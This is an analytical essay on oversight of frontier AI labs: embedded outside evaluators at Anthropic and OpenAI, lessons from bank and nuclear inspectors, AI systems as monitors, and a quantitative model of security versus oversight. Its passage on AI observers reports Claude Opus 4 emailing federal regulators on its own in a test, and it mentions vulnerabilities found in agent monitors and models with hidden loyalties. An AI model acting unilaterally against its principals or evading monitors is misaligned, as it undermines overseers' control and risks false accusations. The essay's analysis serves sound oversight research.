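A lab can lose observers by shortening its access lists, giving their work to AI agents, or making staff afraid to ask questions. It could then bring in other people to watch, as Anthropic and OpenAI both began to do in autumn 2026. Outside evaluators, company directors, government officials and AI systems could each notice and report some of what an engineer on the project used to.

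### Five tests for a substitute

| Test | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Access to the facts | Can the observer see raw records and question the people involved, or only read the lab's own account? |
| Competence | Would the observer recognise a problem on seeing it? |
| Independence from the lab | Who chooses the observer, who pays, and who can end the arrangement? |
| Freedom to report | Whom can the observer tell, and what can the lab remove first? |
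| Number | How many observers are there, and would they all miss or excuse the same things? |

Doing well on one test doesn't make up for failing another. The lawyer who reviewed the American surveillance programme by himself had access and legal training, but his mistakes went uncorrected because nobody else could check his work.

Engineers are usually numerous and competent, and have good access. They have little independence, because the lab pays them and can dismiss them. A substitute therefore doesn't need to resemble the engineers it replaces, and it adds the most where they were weak.

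### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The company described its first arrangement, with six staff from METR, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

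Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

An assessment METR published three weeks later is the best evidence so far of what such access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

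METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the real figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

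The public can check very little of the reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. These redaction rights were much broader than those announced in October, perhaps because the work had started in August. Later assessments should show whether the narrower categories announced in October let METR publish more.

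A lab doesn't always use its formal rights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but the company redacted nothing.

METR also does well on competence, and has shown that it will disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence.

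METR's independence is harder to judge. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. However, METR accepts free use of the labs' models, and it couldn't do this kind of work if the labs withdrew its access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, its staff have close social ties to lab employees, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed the social ties. The October terms address some of Gyges's concerns about publication, but they don't give METR a right to continued access.

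Having fewer people is also a serious problem. Suppose a lab loses 30 engineers, each of whom had a 1% chance of noticing some subtle problem. Together they had a 26% chance. To match that, six assessors would each need about a 5% chance. That is plausible for people who look for problems all day, but they may not know what normal work at the lab looks like. They also share an employer, so their chances aren't fully independent.

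Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet "audit" a lab in the ordinary sense. An auditor checks accounts against settled standards, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If two competent evaluators can reasonably disagree about the same evidence, a verdict published without that evidence is worth much less, so Cotra wants labs to publish the evidence itself.

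### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each has an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
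| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some results | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The scopes come from OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can tell the public which requests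 OpenAI refused.

When outside assessors get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. By this standard, OpenAI's arrangements improve on ordinary pre-release testing. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use.

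The weakest part of the arrangement is contact with staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer who wanted to ask quietly whether a test result looked wrong would first have to reveal herself to her employer, which few would do after the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

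OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The rule about confirming what employees say is sensible because it keeps an assessor from publishing a rumour. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But an executive can still withhold confirmation of facts that only an insider would know.

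Transluce's restriction on internal models is also a drawback because the public will learn nothing from this pilot about unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. The full findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside management will read them.

### Examiners who live with the firm

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners US bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous in one respect, since a bank can't remove its examiners and they can demand records by law, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

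Resident examiners have often failed even with legal powers. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. Within weeks of arriving, one person he interviewed had seen signs of capture, meaning that examiners had come to share the bank's point of view.

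Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked on its team at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and later said her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The Fed dismissed her after seven months. It denied that her findings were the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, the case shows that an assessor also needs protection from her own managers, who may value a good relationship with the firm more than she does.

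Having many examiners doesn't help if they look in the wrong place. When a JPMorgan Chase trading unit lost about $6 billion in 2012, roughly 110 federal examiners worked at the bank, by press counts at the time, but none was based in that unit's offices. A lab that decides which training run or which tests an assessor may see could also leave the assessor looking in the wrong place, without deceiving anyone.

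The rules for nuclear plants are stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each working plant, normally for no more than seven years at one site. The inspectors can't own shares in the companies they regulate. Federal rules require the plant to give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and forbid staff to warn one another that an inspector is coming. Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access, but no law stops them from withdrawing it.

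Rotating inspectors and banning them from owning shares didn't prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The resident inspectors hadn't recognised the problem. A few months earlier, the commission had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. The commission's inspector general later concluded that it did this largely to save the owner money, which its chairman disputed. If the inspector general was right, the capture was at the commission's headquarters, and rotating inspectors between sites would have made no difference.

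These are notorious failures, and nobody counts the accidents that resident inspectors prevented. Better evidence about independence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

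The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. But labs currently use only some of those measures. They don't pay METR or Transluce for their work, but they do choose their assessors, and nobody routinely repeats the assessors' work. A public body could stop labs from choosing their own assessors by assigning them instead, without giving anyone more access to secrets.

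### Directors and officials

Directors, unlike outside assessors, can dismiss the chief executive, but they often know little about what happens inside the company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. When the board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Formal independence gave the directors little power without information or the support of the staff. A board committee that receives unredacted reports from outside assessors should have better access to information, although directors who meet a few times a year will depend on someone else to explain the reports.

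Government evaluators with clearances can assess classified projects that METR's staff can't. Once a lab's project is classified, an assessor without a clearance has to leave, just when many of the employees' own routes for reporting close. Officials may also have secret knowledge that labs lack, and some tests can be graded only by people with that knowledge. In 2024, for example, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons began testing Anthropic's Claude in a classified setting to find out whether it revealed dangerous weapons information.

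Government evaluators are independent of the lab but not of the government, which may be the lab's customer. They mostly test models, so they might not learn that a manager had switched off a safeguard. They also can't tell the public what they find in a classified test. They are therefore a better check on a dangerous model than on a dangerous decision that their superiors favour.

Cleared inspectors general have stronger powers over records and a duty to report to Congress, but someone still has to admit them to the compartment. The National Security Agency's inspector general didn't learn of the warrantless surveillance programme until August 2002, ten months after it began. The president can also remove most inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night without the 30 days' notice to Congress that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled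 the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them. Inspectors general would be useful on a lab's government contracts, but they have no general authority over its commercial work.

### AI systems as observers

AI could read far more of a lab's records than any of these people, and labs already use it to monitor their AI agents. Some researchers have also considered letting a model report serious misconduct by the humans it works for.

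In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence of falsified trial data. It had been instructed to act boldly and had an email tool, so it wrote to federal regulators. Anthropic hadn't intended the model to act as a whistleblower, and warned that a model could do this on incomplete or misleading information. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says Claude should for now basically rule out reporting to outsiders without authorisation, because the model's judgement isn't good enough yet and society has no procedures for handling such reports. Claude can still object openly or refuse to help.

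False reports would be a large problem. Suppose agents perform a million tasks a day, one of which involves serious misconduct by a person. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly reports one innocent task in 10,000 would produce about 100 false reports a day, and fewer than one report in 100 would be genuine. A regulator who received every report would soon stop reading them. Someone could also forge documents to make a model accuse an innocent colleague. Both problems would be easier to manage if the reports went to a human assessor inside the lab, who could check the records before accusing anyone.

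A more basic problem is that the lab controls the model. An executive with something to hide could rewrite the monitor's instructions, cut it off from certain logs or retrain it. Running more copies wouldn't help, since they would share its flaws. An AI monitor therefore has very good access but little independence.

Outsiders could control the monitor instead. An assessor might choose a model from a different company, hide its instructions from the lab's managers, and occasionally plant a fake incident to see whether a report arrives. Transluce will be able to use some of its own tools and tests at OpenAI, which is a small step in this direction. The lab would still supply the logs, so the assessor would need a way to confirm that they were complete. METR has also published tests that found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents.

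### The security cost of assessors

A security team can object that every assessor is another person with access, and may know the secrets of several labs. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy who recruited one of its researchers might learn about both. METR's own systems are also a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and probed its infrastructure in May. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses.

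METR reduces the risk by limiting what its own people know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved have information about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. This makes a recruited researcher less valuable, but as with the labs' own small cleared teams, though on a smaller scale, it also leaves fewer colleagues able to notice if the METR team working with a lab has become too friendly with it.

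Adding outside assessors increases the risk of theft only slightly. With the illustrative 0.1% yearly chance that any one person steals, adding six assessors to a list of 300 people raises the yearly chance of at least one theft from 25.9% to 26.4%. If the lab also withdrew access from 30 people who no longer needed it, the chance would fall to about 24%. In a compartment of 50 people, adding six assessors raises the chance from 4.9% to 5.4%.

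Assessors don't usually need their own copy of the model weights, and they can work on the lab's premises using its devices. Training methods are harder to protect, so a lab could reasonably keep the most valuable ones out of an assessor's scope unless they bear on safety. Someone other than the project's manager should decide which methods bear on safety.

If a lab can admit only a dozen outsiders, it would probably do better to take four people from each of three organisations than twelve from one. The same number of people would be able to steal, but no single employer could silence them all.

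## Whether security and oversight conflict, measure by measure

An outside assessor or employee who can read a lab's test results but can't copy its weights can observe the lab's work without being able to steal the weights. If labs could arrange all access this way, security teams and their critics would have little to disagree about. But this is much easier to do for some assets than for others, and several common security measures aren't designed to do it.

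### Theft and silence in one model

Let *a* be the number of people with custody of a lab's weights and *s* the number with visibility, including those with custody. Each person with custody has a yearly chance *p* of stealing them, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᵃ. Each person with visibility has a chance *q* of noticing and reporting a given piece of serious misconduct, so the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − q)ˢ. The table uses illustrative values of 0.1% for *p* and 1% for *q*.

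| People with custody | People with visibility | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that misconduct goes unreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5% | 60% |
| 180 | 180 | 16% | 16% |
| 300 | 300 | 26% | 5% |
| 50 | 300 | 5% | 5% |

If the lab keeps a single list for both purposes, each name it removes makes theft less likely but silence more likely. No single list can bring both chances below about 16%, the point where they are equal, but separate lists can bring both down to about 5%.

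The benefit of separate lists depends on p. If p were 0.01%, a single list of 300 would give a 3% chance of theft and a 5% chance of silence, so security and oversight would almost never conflict. The known rate of spying by Americans with clearances is even lower, although few of them handle anything as attractive as a leading model's weights. A lab that doesn't know its p is safer with separate lists, because they help if p is high and do little harm otherwise.

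The risk of sabotage gives the lab another reason to want many observers. Suppose each of the 50 people who can alter a training run has a 0.1% yearly chance of trying to sabotage it, and each observer has a 1% chance of noticing an attempt in time. The chance of a successful attempt is then about 3% a year with 50 observers and about 0.2% with 300. So even a security team that cared only about protecting the model would want more people to see the run.

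### Where the model misleads

Anyone who sees a training method can remember it, so everyone with visibility into algorithmic insights also has custody of them. The lab therefore cannot keep separate lists for visibility and custody of these insights.

The value of q also depends on how safe people feel. If 300 observers think the lab could easily identify who made a report, and q falls to 0.5%, the chance of silence rises from 5% to 22%. At 0.2% it rises to 55%, only slightly lower than with 50 observers who feel safe. Those 50 observers would do as well as 300 if each were six times as likely to report. Protecting pay is one way to raise q. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that frontier labs pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which legislation doesn't explicitly protect from retaliation. A law that did so might improve oversight without giving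 anyone access to more documents.

The two percentages also measure different things. Theft has a chance of happening every year, whereas silence matters only if there is misconduct to report, and the harms may be very different in size. Suppose serious misconduct happens one year in ten, and each observer has a 0.1% yearly chance of leaking what they see. If unreported misconduct does w times as much harm as a leak, the expected yearly loss, measured in leaks, is

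1 − (1 − p)ˢ + 0.1w(1 − q)ˢ

An extra observer increases the loss from leaks and reduces the loss from silence. The total loss is lowest when these two changes cancel out. With these numbers, that happens when s is about 110 times the natural logarithm of w.

| Harm from unreported misconduct, compared with a leak | Best number of observers |
|---|---|
| The same | Almost none |
| 3 times as bad | About 120 |
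| 10 times as bad | About 255 |
| 100 times as bad | About 510 |

w might be low for a training recipe that would save a rival years of work, in which case a short list would make sense. It could easily be 100 for the result of a failed safety test, which would help a thief very little. If two people disagreed tenfold about the harm, with one putting w at 10 and the other at 100, they would disagree only twofold about the number of observers.

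### Separating custody from visibility

Separation works best for weights, because people can learn a lot about a model by using it, without having the file. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts the weights in enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Suppose the limit is one megabyte a second and the weights take up two terabytes. Copying them out would take more than three weeks of uninterrupted transfer, but the same connection could carry over 100,000 words of the model's answers every second. Hundreds of people could question the model without having a practical way to take the file.

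Some overseers do need the weights. Interpretability researchers study what a model is doing by examining its internal calculations, and they may be the people most likely to find a goal that its answers don't reveal. The draft places their work inside the enclaves, where it bans interactive coding and allows only code that the lab has tested and signed. A researcher who saw something odd might have to write a new program and wait for approval before investigating each follow-up question. A lab could shorten the wait by approving a set of standard tools in advance, but the restrictions would still hinder oversight.

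Changing a model is also easier than copying it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how small groups could use AI to seize power, notes that technical staff often fine-tune models (train them a little further) for research. Any fine-tuning run could produce a version without safeguards. The report suggests logging all these runs and automatically testing the resulting models.

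A lab can protect insights only by limiting how much of a method each observer sees. A reviewer checking whether a new method makes a model harder to monitor may need test results from before and after the change, but not the settings that make the method efficient. Forethought also raises the possibility of an AI system that answers auditors' questions about sensitive data without leaking it. This could work for narrow questions, but the auditor would have to trust the answers of a system that the lab would probably be running.

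Sometimes the fact a lab wants to keep secret is also the safety problem. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly had a design that made its reasoning harder for humans to read, and nobody could have explained the danger properly without revealing something about that design. In cases like this, the lab has to accept either a higher risk of a leak or fewer reviewers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others stay valuable for years. A lab could ease the conflict between security and oversight by setting an expiry date for each compartment, after which reviewers from other teams could read everything in it. A review a year later can't prevent the original harm, but a manager who expects one has less reason to think a problem will stay hidden.

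For records of tests and decisions, whether security and oversight conflict depends largely on how people write the records. A record that a model failed a test for deceiving users, and that a named manager approved its release anyway, is almost useless to a competitor. Adding the training settings makes the document worth stealing, and adding working instructions for getting around the model's safeguards makes it dangerous. A security team will then reasonably restrict the whole document. If the result and the decision are on one page and the sensitive details are in an appendix, the team can restrict only the appendix and let hundreds of people read the page.

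This won't always work, because some of the best evidence about what a lab is doing is also useful to its rivals. Anthropic redacted METR's October assessment for this reason.

An employee who can read a record but not copy it may also struggle to prove what it said. In *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, an online forum discussion, one commenter argues that a whistleblower would need proof, such as the output of a model's research, because people would dismiss an unsupported claim of rapid progress as hype. But an employee who took such files could lose her job.

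A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, could help. It reveals practically nothing about the file's contents but changes if anyone alters them. Forethought recommends storing fingerprints of finished models in several safe places, so that people can check the weights for tampering. A lab could do the same for its test records and leave the codes with an outsider. The employee would then only need to tell the state attorney general which record to demand, and the fingerprint would show whether the lab had changed it since.

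### What each measure does

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how the measures work, since there is little direct evidence about most of their effects at AI labs.

| Measure | Theft | Sabotage | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central storage of weights | Much harder | Somewhat harder | Little cost if staff can still query the model |
| Two-person rule | Harder for a lone insider | Harder for a lone insider | Helps if the second person is free to refuse |
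| Tamper-evident logs | Easier to trace | Easier to detect and undo | Help if someone outside the project can read them |
| Need-to-know compartments | Each thief gets less | Fewer people can interfere, but fewer can notice | Large cost |
| Publication review | Fewer accidental disclosures | Little effect | A cost if managers can block criticism |
| Communications monitoring | Easier to detect | Easier to detect | A cost, because reporters are easier to identify |
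| Mandatory leave and duty rotation | Exposes continuing theft, but adds a few people with custody | Exposes hidden changes | Helps |
| Protected reporting channels | Colleagues may report a thief | Colleagues may report a saboteur | Help |

The measures that weaken oversight the most mainly protect insights. A lab that wanted to protect only its weights could rely mostly on central storage, the two-person rule, logs and rotation, and would lose few observers. This is one reason to be suspicious when a lab cites the value of its weights to justify stopping engineers from talking to other teams.

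The two-person rule requires someone other than the person making a change to review it. The reviewer could notice a request to turn off monitoring as well as an attempt to steal a file. The government text that Thiergart and colleagues adopt advises organisations to consider rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. Rotation also helps against pressure from above, because an executive who wants something approved quietly can't count on getting the same cooperative reviewer each time. But if every possible reviewer works for that executive, the second approval may add very little.

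Logs that nobody can overwrite can serve both security and oversight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that labs at level 4 keep their security and access logs this way so that intruders can't cover their tracks. A lab could store safety results and release decisions the same way, which would prevent executives from quietly revising them. Managers may not welcome this. Forethought warns that detailed logs create legal risk because a court could order a company to hand them over, though that possibility is a benefit for oversight.

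Two other measures at level 4 make records less useful as evidence. The first is working copies that expire or delete themselves. The original stays in storage, but an engineer who returns to her copy may find it gone. The second is planting slightly false versions of training recipes or internal documents to trace leaks. An engineer could then report a discrepancy that the security team had created, or ignore a real one because she assumed it was planted. A lab can avoid this second problem by never planting false details in safety records.

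Compartments can make oversight look like theft. At level 3, monitoring software raises an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several compartments to one place. A spy might do this, but so would a safety reviewer comparing how five teams had handled the same failed test. The lab could give reviewers standing permission to do this and let someone outside the security team check how they use it. Otherwise, investigators would most often question the people best placed to spot a pattern across teams.

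Publication review interferes with oversight much less if the reviewer can remove only specific secrets and has to decide within, say, two weeks. An open-ended review lets a manager delay a criticism until it is no longer relevant. The choice of reviewer also matters, because a security officer has less reason than a communications department to object to an embarrassing paper that contains no secrets.

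Monitoring is harder to fix. Even software that ignores the content of messages can record that an engineer called a law firm the day after reading a bad test result. A lab could exclude contact with lawyers, regulators and approved assessors from monitoring, but a spy could try to exploit the exemption by posing as one of them. A better compromise may be to record such contacts in a separate system that investigators can search only with permission from someone outside management.

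Mandatory leave seems to be one of the measures that improve oversight most for the security risk they add. Suppose a lab has ten people with custody of its weights and trains four more as stand-ins. At the illustrative rate, the yearly chance of theft rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. But anyone hiding a continuing theft, a sabotaged run or misleading results has to hand the work to someone else for a couple of weeks every year.

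### Reporting channels as a security measure

RAND's 2026 report, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, lists whistleblower protection among its measures against insider threats, along with security training and exit procedures for departing staff. There are good reasons to think a reporting channel could reduce leaks, though the report doesn't claim that it does.

Colleagues are often the first to notice an insider threat. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' data, tips uncovered far more frauds than any other method. An engineer might notice a teammate photographing a screen long before any software flagged it. She is more likely to report it if she trusts the lab not to overreact. Some of Jack Teixeira's colleagues in the Air National Guard feared an overreaction.

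An internal reporting channel can also give a worried employee an alternative to leaking to the press. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous can stay silent, report the concern internally, go to an official or leak. If an internal report leads to an investigation and a reply, fewer people should feel that they have to leak, and the lab learns about the problem before a journalist does.

This depends on the lab acting on the reports. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about problems with the FBI's forensic tests before he went public. If a lab ignores reports, the channel may even increase leaks, because staff will have evidence that nobody inside will act. The security team could also use the channel to identify critics, and one such case could stop everyone from trusting it.

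The best evidence for this view comes from ordinary companies. In a 2020 study of hotline records from public American firms, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that firms whose employees used the hotline more tended to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in settlements. The hotlines may not explain the difference, since well-run firms might have both better hotlines and fewer scandals. The study also didn't measure leaks of secrets. But it suggests that a large number of internal reports shouldn't alarm a lab's directors.

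### Rival views of the conflict

Some people think a lab can't have strong security without losing oversight. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* makes the strongest case for this view from the side of oversight. The group, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects labs to divide their staff into silos as security improves. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the most advanced AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The government would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one could leak.

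AI Futures Project expects the Chinese government, the intended target of the secrecy, to find out what American labs are doing anyway. It points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. The comparison is good, but it doesn't show that secrecy failed completely, since Soviet spies did best at Los Alamos, where information was least compartmentalized.

A security hawk can also accept that the goals conflict and still choose security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, the chapter of *Situational Awareness* that makes the case for secrecy, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns that on the current course the leading Chinese AI labs will in effect be the ones in San Francisco and London, because their work can be stolen. If he is right, careful oversight at an American lab doesn't protect anyone from a stolen copy that someone else runs without oversight. This is a serious argument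 for guarding weights and the most valuable training methods, but a much weaker one for hiding a failed safety test from the lab's own engineers.

Forethought makes the best case that security and oversight are compatible. In its view, the greatest threat to a lab's models comes from insiders, especially senior executives who could demand special permissions. An executive might use them to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve that executive's interests. Security measures therefore have to constrain executives too. Separate human teams would control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people would review all the code used to build a model. These controls would also obstruct a foreign spy.

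Forethought also wants information about a lab's capabilities and safeguards to reach many employees, officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors. The policy paper *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* says lawmakers can design reporting rules that avoid trade-secret violations. The rules for confidential reports to officials already do roughly this.

This case is convincing for measures that stop people from secretly changing a model. It is less convincing for measures that keep methods secret, because each additional reviewer could reveal those methods. Forethought itself accepts that concerns about national security and intellectual property will sometimes prevent publication.

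The evidence best fits the view that whether security and oversight conflict depends on the asset. Even AI Futures Project holds a version of this view. It wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and outside scientists to examine the argument that they are safe, but doesn't want terrorists to get the weights. A lab can secure its weights strongly and still have many observers. It often can't do the same with algorithmic insights, though hiding them may weaken oversight relatively little, since Buck and Anders consider algorithms the least important thing that insiders know. Safety records are valuable to overseers and mostly of little use to thieves, so they should be the easiest to share.

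The main weakness of this view is that someone has to sort the information, and that will usually be the lab. A manager can call a failed test an algorithmic insight. Some categories also overlap, since access to weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A lab that adopts this approach therefore needs somebody outside the project to hear disputes about how documents are categorized.

### A minimum number of informed people

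To keep cuts to access from going too far, a lab could set a minimum number of people who must know what each project is doing. The existing proposals don't specify one. Forethought asks for "a significant number of employees" without saying how many. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested, even as AI takes over the work, but a lab could claim to meet that standard with only three people. AI Futures Project gives a number for outsiders, proposing that at least 10,000 external researchers get monitored access to every model a lab uses internally.

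The model can suggest a rough figure for insiders. It depends heavily on how likely each person is to notice and report a problem.

| Chance that each observer notices and reports | Observers needed to cut silence to 20% | Observers needed to cut silence to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 160 | About 300 |
| 5% | 32 | 59 |
| 10% | 16 | 29 |
| 20% | 8 | 14 |

These figures assume independent observers, so a real lab would need more. They also suggest that the quality of the observers matters at least as much as the number. Suppose AI agents do most of the work on a project and only ten engineers remain, each with a 1% chance of reporting a given problem. The chance that nobody reports it is 90%. If the lab adds 30 reviewers from other departments whose job is to look for problems, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does falls to 19%. The reviewers don't need custody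 of the weights, so adding them need not change the risk of weight theft.

A rule that set only a minimum number of people would be easy to evade. A lab could add 30 salespeople who never opened a file, or 30 researchers who all owed their jobs to the project's director. A useful rule would count only people who can read and understand the raw records, are free to take a concern outside the lab, and have looked at the project recently. It would also cap how many could come from one reporting line. AI agents wouldn't count, since copies of one model share the same blind spots and the lab controls whom they can tell.

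The lab's access system already logs who opened which records, so it could check most of this automatically. It could withhold computing power from any project with too few active observers, much as it blocks a sensitive action that lacks a second approval. The lab should report only the totals to managers, because they could use a list of who reads the safety records most closely to identify likely whistleblowers.

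Someone would still have to stop the chief executive from switching the rule off. The directors or another body with some independence from management could do it. At Anthropic, a candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect board members. Since April 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy has let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. The trust could ask at every briefing how many informed people each project has, though it would have to rely on the company's answer unless an embedded assessor could check the access logs.

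*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a single national AI programme, recommends a team that monitors risks separately from the people who manage them. A similar team inside a lab could keep the count. It would have more technical knowledge than most directors but less power to resist the chief executive.

A lab could make a minimum number of informed people legally enforceable in California without a new law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Anthropic has proposed that such frameworks describe how employees can raise concerns and what protects them from retaliation. If a lab also included the minimum in its framework, the state attorney general could enforce it, and an employee who noticed that too few people were informed could report a breach of the law. The lab could later remove the rule, but it would have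 to publish and justify the change.

Classified projects would need a different enforcer, because state officials couldn't inspect the access lists. Congress could require a minimum number of cleared employees and reviewers in contracts for advanced AI, and an inspector general could check the lists. That minimum would probably be smaller than on an ordinary project, since clearances take time and some staff couldn't get one. With fewer people cleared, it matters more that they report to different managers and have a protected way to contact Congress.
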